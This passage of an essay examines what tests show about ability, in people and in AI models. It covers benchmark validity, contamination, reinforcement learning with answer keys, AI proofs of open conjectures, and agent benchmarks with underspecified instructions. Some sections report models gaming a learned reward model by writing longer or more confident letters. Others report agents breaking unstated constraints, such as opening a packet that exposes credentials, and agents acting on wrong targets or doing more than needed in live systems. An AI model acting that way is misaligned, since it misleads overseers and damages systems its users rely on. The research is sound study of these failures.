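The estimates fell mainly because earlier researchers had overcorrected for the absence of applicants who weren't hired. They had taken the correction from studies that tested applicants and measured their performance later, then applied it to every study, although about 80% of the studies had tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually hired those people by some other method, so their scores on the new test varied almost as much as applicants' scores would have and needed little correction. Critics have replied that the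 range of scores can be narrow in such studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but think the necessary conditions are rare.

A correlation of 0.3 is typical of the middle of the table. It means that about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in performance is shared with the test score. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test can be expected to perform 0.3 standard deviations above average at work, which is about the 62nd percentile. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone from the top half of the test has a 60% chance of being in the top half at work, compared with 40% for someone from the bottom half. Those odds are quite useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but they are a weak basis for trusting any one person with a difficult client.

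The correlations also vary widely around their averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. For mental ability, a later analysis of 113 studies from this century found a correlation of only 0.23, perhaps because more jobs now depend on teamwork.

Sackett and colleagues conclude that measures built around a particular job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. Their ranking gives less support to the idea that a good test has to be as open-ended as the work, because job-knowledge tests, which can have an answer key, do at least as well as work samples. In people, then, success on well-defined questions about a job is some evidence of how well they will do it.

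### Whether the inference carries over to AI models

All of this evidence comes from people who had professional training as well as a test score. A candidate for an American medical licence also needs a medical degree, and the hospitalists had finished several years of supervised training. Examiners can leave many abilities untested because nearly every candidate has them, or because they usually develop alongside the knowledge that the examination covers.

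Suppose that 80% of trainees who pass a finance examination would ask a client about a missing interest rate, but only 40% of those who fail would. Passing then predicts asking, even though no question tests it. An AI model that passes may have learned the formulas from text without the habit of asking, or it may ask more reliably than any trainee. Because the 80% figure comes from trainees, we can't use it to predict whether the model would ask.

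When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it stressed the model's results in professional examinations, including a reported place in the top tenth on the bar examination. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suspected that the training data included some of the test questions, which would make the model like Messick's musician who already knows the piece. Their main objection was that models solve problems differently from people, so a test designed for people is "meaningless for bots".

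If a model reaches its answers differently from people, the evidence collected on doctors and lawyers doesn't apply to it, and no one has yet validated the examination for models. This doesn't show that the scores are meaningless, because the examination might still predict models' work well. Messick likewise regarded it as an empirical question whether a score means the same thing in a new population.

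Bean and colleagues describe what would count as such evidence for benchmarks. A bar examination has *face validity* as a test of legal skill, which means only that it looks like one. *Content validity* requires that the questions cover all the important parts of the skill. Researchers also have to check whether the scores correlate with tests of similar abilities and not with tests of different ones.

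Testing whether an examination predicts performance is in one respect easier with models than with people. Hospitals do not let candidates who fail treat patients, so studies of people lack data on how those candidates would have performed. But researchers can give the same work, in a safe setting, to models that pass an examination and models that fail it.

### When every benchmark ranks models alike

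Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if models that do well on one kind of task reliably do well on others. There is considerable evidence that they do, at least on benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor, in effect a weighted average of the scores, accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a share of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and cites an earlier figure of 66% for 591 models.

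The size of the correlations behind such a figure is easy to work out in a simple case. If every pair of *k* tests correlates at *r*, the main component accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1) × r)/k.

With five tests, a share of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.88, far higher than any hiring test's correlation with job performance. If the tests were uncorrelated, the share would be 20%, apart from chance variation.

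*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, not one, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). *Safetywashing* (2024) reports strong correlations between most benchmarks, but weaker ones for a set of mathematics problems and a test of predicting words. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a programming benchmark and a hard knowledge benchmark have a correlation of only 0.04. This may be weak evidence of an exception, because some correlations in the analysis may rest on as few as five models. With five, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 would run from about −0.87 to 0.89, which includes strong correlations in either direction.

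The scale of training may explain the strong correlations. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) studied 77 models from 21 families and found that a few components captured most of the differences in their benchmark scores. Within each family, those components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A large model beats a small one at nearly everything, much as a twelve-year-old beats a six-year-old at both spelling and the long jump. That doesn't make spelling and jumping one ability, and a spelling test would be a poor way to choose between two twelve-year-old jumpers.

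These samples may include too wide a range of models to guide buyers, whereas the studies of doctors had the opposite problem of covering too narrow a range of people. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across all models, but a buyer is considering only the leading ones, whose scores on the first benchmark vary a third as much. If the relation between the benchmarks is otherwise the same, their correlation among the leading models is about 0.57. Scores that separate weak models from strong ones well can therefore be a much poorer guide to which strong model to buy.

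*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they correlate with tests of something else. If all the tests correlate highly, a mathematics score may measure general capability well and still reveal little about mathematics in particular. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise treats the single factor as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

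The benchmarks used to derive these factors mostly consist of questions with an answer key, and factor analysis can't detect an ability that none of the tests requires. Scores on ten such benchmarks could correlate perfectly across 156 models even if no question called for asking the client what they wanted. To find out whether that ability belongs to the same factor, researchers would have to add scores from several open tasks and compare models trained on a similar scale.

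## AI results on examinations, competitions and open mathematical problems

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a benchmark of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored 44%. Over the next six years, AI models mastered most of the well-known examinations and competitions that have an answer key, and by 2026 they were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

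### Scores from 2020 to 2025

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3, 2020: 44% | OpenAI's o1, 2024: about 92% |
| MedQA, questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination | Google's Med-PaLM, 2022: 68% | OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025: about 96% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | GPT-3 with extra training, 2021: about 55% | GPT-4, 2023: 92% |
| MATH, problems from school competitions | Best model in 2021: 7% | o1, 2024: about 95%, on a sample of 500 |
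| International Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind, 2024: 28 of 42 points | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025: 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score |
| Programming contests | DeepMind's AlphaCode, 2022: about the level of the median entrant | OpenAI, 2025: all 12 problems of the university world finals |

By 2026 the first four tests were of little use for comparing leading models. Some of the remaining errors come from faulty questions, since one audit of MMLU estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain mistakes. The 2025 contest results are more impressive, partly because the problems were new when the models attempted them. The best student team at the programming finals solved 11 of the 12 problems.

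GPT-4's bar examination result shows how an accurate score can give a false impression. In 2023 GPT-4 earned about 298 of 400 points on the Uniform Bar Examination, which is a pass in every state that uses it, and OpenAI placed it in the top tenth of candidates. Eric Martínez reanalysed the ranking in 2024 and found that it appeared to come from a February sitting in Illinois. Many people who sit in February have failed the previous July, so the ranking compared GPT-4 with a weak group of candidates. Martínez estimated that the same score would fall at about the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of those taking the examination for the first time, and the 48th of those who passed.

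On the essays alone, Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Essays are the part of the examination that most resembles legal work, but the low ranking may not indicate a serious weakness in that work. Official examiners hadn't marked GPT-4's essays, and in the Nevada study of newly admitted lawyers, essay scores were less closely related to later ratings than multiple-choice scores were. Martínez's correction shows how GPT-4 compared with human candidates on the examination, but not how well it would have advised a client.

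### Remembered questions and familiar answers

A model's training data may include the test or a close copy of it. Suppose a model would solve 70% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, and the score alone does not show that the six extra points come from memorisation.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data, measured this effect in 2024. They commissioned about 1,200 new word problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty, and tested a range of models on both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, as one would expect if memorisation was part of the cause. The leading models showed hardly any drop. Memorisation had therefore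 inflated some scores, but it couldn't explain why the best models could do school arithmetic.

A model can also exploit patterns in questions it has never seen. In medical questions, certain symptoms often appear with a certain diagnosis, and a model may choose that diagnosis without working through the case. Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested for this in 2025 by replacing the correct option in MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". A model that worked through the case could still reject the three wrong options. A clinician removed the questions that no longer made sense, which left 68.

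All six models did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for OpenAI's o3-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering, and by 26 to 38 points for the other four. With 68 questions, a 9-point fall is a net loss of only six correct answers, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but a 38-point fall is a net loss of 26, which is too many to attribute to chance.

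The altered questions may also be inherently harder. People tend to find "none of the above" items difficult because they have to be sure that every other option is wrong. Only doctors' scores on the same 68 questions would show how much of the fall was specific to the models. Still, doctors don't choose from four options in practice, and they regularly have to notice that none of the usual diagnoses fits. The better results of the two reasoning models suggest that training could reduce this weakness.

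### Why training favours a checkable answer

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and a training program makes successful attempts more likely. The program needs a number, called the reward, that measures how good each attempt was. When a task has an answer key, the program can calculate the reward automatically.

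Take the present-value exercise whose answer is 257.71. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, say eight. Suppose two of them end in 257.71. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The program then scores each answer by how far it lies from the average:

correct answer: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73

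wrong answer: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the steps in the two correct answers become a little more probable and those in the wrong answers a little less, and it repeats this for many questions. Nobody has to show the model how to discount a payment, because training reinforces any line of reasoning that tends to end in the right number. If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions must also be ones the model can sometimes answer correctly.

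In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards from simple rules, mainly whether the final answer was correct. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

The client's question about whether to pay 250 for three payments has no reference answer against which the training program can check a response. A developer could hire advisers to mark the answers, but marking eight letters for each of 100,000 such questions, at fifteen minutes a letter, would take 200,000 hours, or about a century of one person's working time. A cheaper method is to have people choose between pairs of answers and train a second model to predict their choices, in effect a software version of Minsky's comparator. The model being trained may then learn to raise its predicted rating without giving better advice,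 for example by writing longer or more confident letters. DeepSeek gave this kind of exploitation as a reason for using rules instead.

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this pattern in a July 2025 essay as "verifier's law". He argued that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He considered a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is and if checks are quick, can be run many at a time, have little noise, and distinguish better attempts from worse ones. He added that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or tests for a program.

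Wei offered no measurements, so "proportional" is best read loosely. The prediction that AI will solve every solvable task of this kind is hard to refute, since anyone can explain a failure by saying that the task has no solution or that the time hasn't come. Models had also learned to write passable letters and summaries by imitating text, without any verifier. The argument is more convincing as an account of where to expect the fastest progress. If it is right, models are better at mathematics than at advising clients partly because success in mathematics was easier for developers to reward.

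Developers have since tried to extend the method to open tasks using rubrics, lists of separate criteria. A rubric for the client's question might give credit for asking what else the client could earn on the money, noticing that the two documents conflict, and finding out when the client needs the cash. Another model checks the answer against each criterion and adds up the credit. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions. On a benchmark of health conversations, it scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's single overall mark.

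In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, from the end of 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues used one model to extract goals and rubrics from published papers, and trained another to write research plans that satisfied them. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of the same model before training for 70% of the goals. Nobody had carried out the plans, so the result shows only how good they looked to experts.

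Training with rubrics could teach a model to ask about a missing interest rate, which training against a numerical answer such as 257.71 would not. The lack of an answer key therefore makes training harder but doesn't permanently prevent it. But whoever writes the rubric has already done part of the work of defining the problem, and the model gets no reward for meeting a requirement that the writer overlooked.

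### Proofs that nobody had written before

AI models can do more than repeat published solutions to exercises, although contamination and answer patterns both suggest otherwise. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show this, because a model can't have memorised the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Lance Fortnow noted in a blog post, *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that the company wrote out its results in full in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean includes the theorem and every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows.

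The following month OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it hadn't made public. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and a typical result took about three hours of computing at the level of the ChatGPT Pro service. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even nearly optimal answers to certain problems. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog, recalled that in January he had expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, but it took seven months.

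#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the solver has to make every condition in a list true, such as "A or B or not C" and "not A or C or D". Each variable can be true or false, so *n* variables allow 2ⁿ combinations, and trying them all takes impractically long once *n* is large. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis says there is some constant *c* above zero such that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time 2 to the power *cn*. Under the hypothesis, better methods might make *c* smaller, but none could reduce it to zero.

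To refute this, someone has to produce one method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Apart from constants and smaller factors, the exponent in OpenAI's paper is

*n* × (log log *n*)/√(log *n*).

With logarithms to base 2, the fraction that multiplies *n* is 8/16, or 1/2, when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, and 16/256, or 1/16, when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The fraction keeps falling towards zero as *n* grows, so no constant *c* works and the hypothesis is false.

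Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. According to its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). People then worked with Claude on the presentation. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

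#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at values of *s* with a real part of 1/2, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below a given size is always close to a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. He published no accompanying paper because the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

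The next day, the volunteers and organisations who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, whose wording experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code's final theorem matched Mathlib's statement word for word. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

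This problem is an especially clear example of one that is well defined in McCarthy's sense, because people could accept the proof within a day even though no one understood it yet.

### Getting the statement right

Lean checks the proof of a theorem, but not whether the theorem is the one people care about. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, sets out four questions for readers, and the first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for the manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves a corollary from the paper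 that Buzzard considers impressive, but not the conjecture itself.

OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, so this is a warning to readers, not evidence of deceit. It also shows that a very well-defined problem can still contain a small ill-defined one, because someone who understands the subject has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the Lean theorem correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough for the refutation.

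When a manuscript has no Lean code, people have to check the argument. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, all without Lean code, because of a sign error.

### What the proofs imply about professional work

These results make it hard to blame a model's failure at a professional task on a general inability of AI to reason at length or find new ideas. Simon doubted that even theorem proving was fully well structured, because a proof may need an idea like the colours in the domino puzzle. AI systems now find such ideas in problems that experts had worked on for decades. These problems are more ill structured, in Simon's sense, than the phrase "well-defined problem" suggests. However, OpenAI's October model was unreleased, and a firm can't assume that the product it buys is as capable.

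The people who used the models could also reliably tell success from failure. OpenAI's model produced about one family of results for every eleven problems it tried. In mathematics that is an excellent result, because a checker can pick out the proofs that work and mathematicians can ignore the rest. An adviser who wrote eleven letters to clients, only one of them sound, would be useless unless somebody could tell which one to send. A high success rate on the first attempt matters much more when nobody can easily check the result, and we can't infer that rate in advisory work from a count of proved theorems.

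An exact goal may also differ from what anyone needs. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number of more than 39,000 digits. It is therefore no faster than the crudest method on any input that fits in a computer. Fortnow adds that it brings nothing new to the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The refutation still answers precisely the question that theorists had posed. But a delivery company that had asked for better routes would not have received them, even though the proof checker would have accepted the proof.

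The same is true of explanation. The security engineer Adam Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, observes that once a formal statement is right, the contents of the proof are in theory irrelevant, as long as one exists. He was writing about software, where a proof can guarantee that a program never breaks a stated rule. Clients usually want reasons as well as a verdict, and so do mathematicians. Gasarch found most of the October papers hard to read, even for experts. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and it has asked outside specialists to organise groups to study them. Poor exposition may be easier to fix than it looks, however, since Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable account of the Unique Games proof and got one.

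People contributed very different amounts to these results. According to press coverage summarized in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence about an expert working with a model. The core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of what a model can do alone once it has an exact question.

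Many professional jobs contain such questions. A structural engineer who has decided how to represent the joints of a beam could hand the rest to a machine and check the answer. The October and November proofs make it very likely that AI can handle such calculations and deductions, including some that no engineer could manage. They don't show whether a model would notice that the real joints turn more than the drawing suggests, because in every case somebody had already specified what was to be proved.

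## Tests that vary how clearly a task is specified

Researchers can test how much a model relies on someone else to define the problem by giving it the same job several times and changing only what they tell it. The files and the correct result stay the same, so a lower success rate points to the missing information rather than to longer or more advanced work. Several groups ran such experiments on AI agents in 2026.

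### Seven versions of 48 tasks

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. The researchers adapted 48 office and software tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each. The full version states the goal, the context (such as which files to use) and the constraints (such as which data are off limits). Each of the other six makes one of these three ambiguous or leaves it out. The researchers ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

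In one task, the full instructions are to count the lines in a text file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with no goal, the agent gets the file's name but no request. For another task, a sales report, the full instructions identify the authoritative source of the figures. The ambiguous version mentions only "available" sources, and the last version omits both the guidance on sources and the instructions for submitting the report.

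A program marked the agent's work against the full version, whichever version the agent had received. To succeed, a run had to be both complete, meaning the agent produced the required output and took the required steps, and compliant, meaning it broke none of the constraints.

| Version | Completed | Compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
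| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Gaps in the goal or context mostly led to unfinished work, while gaps in the constraints hardly affected completion but often led to finished work that broke a constraint. When the constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full instructions, but they broke a constraint in every completed run.

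Unclear instructions also made the agents less consistent. With full instructions, 85.0% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three runs, and 67.0% succeeded in all three. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 39.7% and 10.8%. Agents that guessed at the goal and were sometimes right would produce this pattern.

The models that did best with full instructions did not stay ahead. These are the success rates, averaged over the four harnesses:

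| Model | Full version | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% |

Scores also depended on the harness. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on the six incomplete versions by 8.6 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

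### Unstated rules, unanswered questions and a time limit

The test's design largely produced the 0% for missing constraints, which looks like the most alarming result. In a task about scheduling a meeting, the full version forbids the agent to open a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes protected credentials. The version without constraints removes both warnings and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction fails, though a conscientious person would probably have opened the packet too.

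The version with ambiguous constraints is somewhat fairer. It tells the agent not to retrieve anything clearly secret, but describes the packet as something used to complete the submission. Both versions show that finishing a job is not evidence that the agent respected a limit it was not told about, which matters to anyone who judges an agent by its output alone. Neither version can show how reckless an agent is.

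The marking of tasks with unclear goals has a similar weakness. An agent told to "pick a suitable summary" fails if it writes a good paragraph about the file, because the hidden target is a number. That is fair if the requester wanted the number, but it doesn't mean the paragraph was poor work. Huang and colleagues did not give the same instructions to people, so the results don't show whether a person would have done better.

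A person would probably have asked. Some agents did ask, but nobody replied, so a sensible question usually ended in a failed run. Huang and colleagues estimated what replies could have achieved. For each run that contained a question, they substituted the average success of the same model and harness on the full version of the same task. Agents asked in 31.8% of the runs with no goal. Averaged over those runs, the substitution adds 76.4 percentage points of success where the agent had failed and takes away 0.9 where it had already succeeded:

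31.8% × (76.4% − 0.9%) = 24.0%

Success without a stated goal would therefore rise by about 24 points, to 36.6%. Even the highest of the six estimates, 36.8% for ambiguous constraints, is less than half of the 76.5% with full instructions. The method assumes perfect replies and ignores any rule the agent broke before it asked, both of which favor higher estimates. But agents that expect a reply might ask more often than these did, so the estimates could also be too low.

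The harness stopped any run that reached 300 seconds. This affected 3.9% of runs with full instructions and 9.5% of those with an ambiguous context, the version it affected most. Even if all the interrupted runs with an ambiguous context had succeeded, the success rate for that version would have been 37.3%. The time limit therefore can't explain the large drops, but it means the evidence covers only jobs that an agent can finish in five minutes.

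The time limit complicates the ranking because it cut off DeepSeek V4 Pro far more often than the GPT models. DeepSeek V4 Flash is easier to compare with the GPT models, since neither it nor they often ran out of time on the incomplete versions. It matched them on the versions with full instructions and did much better on the incomplete ones. Unanswered questions don't explain its lead, since the five models rank in the same order in the estimate that allows for replies. Success on fully specified tasks was therefore a poor guide to which of these models would do best on incomplete ones. Flash may still lead because it is more willing to finish a task by guessing, which some users would not want.

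### Agents that can ask

Researchers can more easily judge whether agents notice a gap in a task's instructions when the agents can ask about it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing benchmarks, had a model pick out details that seemed both important and hard to guess, and deleted one or two of them. They gave agents a tool to question a simulated user, a language model that knew the original instructions and answered only questions about the deleted details.

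They then ran agents on each shortened task to see whether the deletion mattered. If every attempt failed, they called the missing detail "outcome-critical". They also tried to exclude deletions that left a clear but different task. For example, cutting the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a request to find all users. *AM-BENCH* has no comparable test, and some of its ambiguous goals could be read as complete requests for a different task.

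On 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both solved every task at least once in three attempts when they had full instructions. With details missing, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 and GPT-5.2 solved 42. With details still missing but the question tool available, they solved 78 and 74 respectively.

The first drop is weak evidence of how often missing details matter in practice. Pu and colleagues selected tasks that leading models could solve in full, then chose the shortened versions so that half were ones on which agents had always failed. A success rate near 50% was therefore expected. The recovery is more informative, because Opus 4.5 regained only 31 of the 53 points it had lost when it could question a user who had every missing detail. It asked questions in only 73% of its runs, and questions that didn't elicit the missing detail may account for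 some of the remaining gap.

More questions did not always lead to more success. GPT-5.2 gained 32 points on these tasks, with questions in 97% of its runs and often more than one per run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same amount with questions in 73% of its runs. On a software-repair benchmark, however, only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's runs included questions and it gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%.

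How often an agent asks questions also depends partly on its instructions, which the user can change. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions in 300 runs. When they described a supervisor sitting beside it, it asked 266 and met more of the tasks' requirements.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether ambiguous information is worse than missing information. In *AM-BENCH*, success was lower when information was missing. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially harmful because agents confidently made a wrong assumption, whereas they sometimes noticed when information was missing entirely. Unanswered questions explain part of the difference. In *AM-BENCH*, agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs with no goal but only 13.2% of runs with an ambiguous one, and once the researchers allowed for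 replies, the missing goal became the less harmful of the two. Agents asked least often when constraints were missing, in 4.9% of runs, because instructions can look complete without them.

### Acting on the wrong object

When an agent has access to live systems, a wrong guess can do more damage than an unfinished report. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this risk with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of task from DevOps, the work of building and running software services. Each task has 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The most precise prompts name the exact object to delete, while the least precise mention only "the old one", which could be any of several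 objects.

The environment and the correct action never changed, and a program compared the system before and after each run. Agents acted on a wrong target or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they took action, depending on the model and harness. The abstract gives this range but does not state that it excludes runs with no action. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

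Precision about the target mattered most. When the target was uniquely named, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and did no more than necessary, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Clarity about the intended action had a smaller effect, with the share falling from 50.9% at its clearest to 29.4% at its vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). A careful human operator would presumably slow down when a mistake would spread.

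Since the task stays fixed, this is good evidence that agents guess at targets. The exact rates may not carry over to current products, because Ji and colleagues switched off the confirmation step that many users keep on, and two of their three models were small and cheap. Agents also differed widely in how often they asked. DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%, while Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's harness makes asking easier. *AM-BENCH* also found large differences between harnesses, so how often an agent asks depends on the harness as well as the model.

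### Patients and professional briefs

Medicine would suit a version of the same experiment with a clear goal and only the facts missing. Researchers could turn written cases with known diagnoses into conversations in which one model plays the patient and another takes the history and makes the diagnosis. The known diagnoses would still serve as the answer key.

If accuracy fell, the model might have missed some of the facts or combined them less well when they were scattered through a conversation. Suppose it diagnoses half of the written cases correctly and collects the complete history in 70% of the conversations. If it failed every case with an incomplete history and still diagnosed half of the others correctly, its accuracy would be 0.7 × 50% = 35%. A result well below 35% would suggest that missing facts were not the only problem.

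Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks based on paid professional work in many occupations. Each prompt supplies the full context, though they acknowledge that people at work often have to find out the context and decide what to work on. When they gave models less context, performance fell. The benchmark's main results therefore apply to professional tasks for which somebody has already written a thorough brief.

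### Time horizons

Researchers can also compare tasks that already differ in how tidy they are. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do, has the best-known data of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a second and 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and used the successful attempts to set each task's length. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

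probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The parameters *h* and β are fitted. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the model's probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the task length called the model's *time horizon*. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

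Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. On a task that takes a person 12 minutes, the expression inside σ is 0.86 × log 5 = 1.38, so the probability of success is 80%. On a five-hour task, it is 20%. The task length at which this model succeeds 80% of the time is therefore five times shorter than its 50% horizon. In METR's data, it was four to six times shorter.

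The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something besides length must affect whether it succeeds.

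Expertise is one candidate. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan pointed out to Rein, who co-wrote the paper, that someone who knows how to solve a certain type of differential equation may take no longer than someone multiplying two-digit numbers by hand, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR deliberately wanted to factor out expertise. He said models could already solve olympiad problems but struggled with everyday chores, and he hoped that task length would come closer to measuring the ability to carry out many steps.

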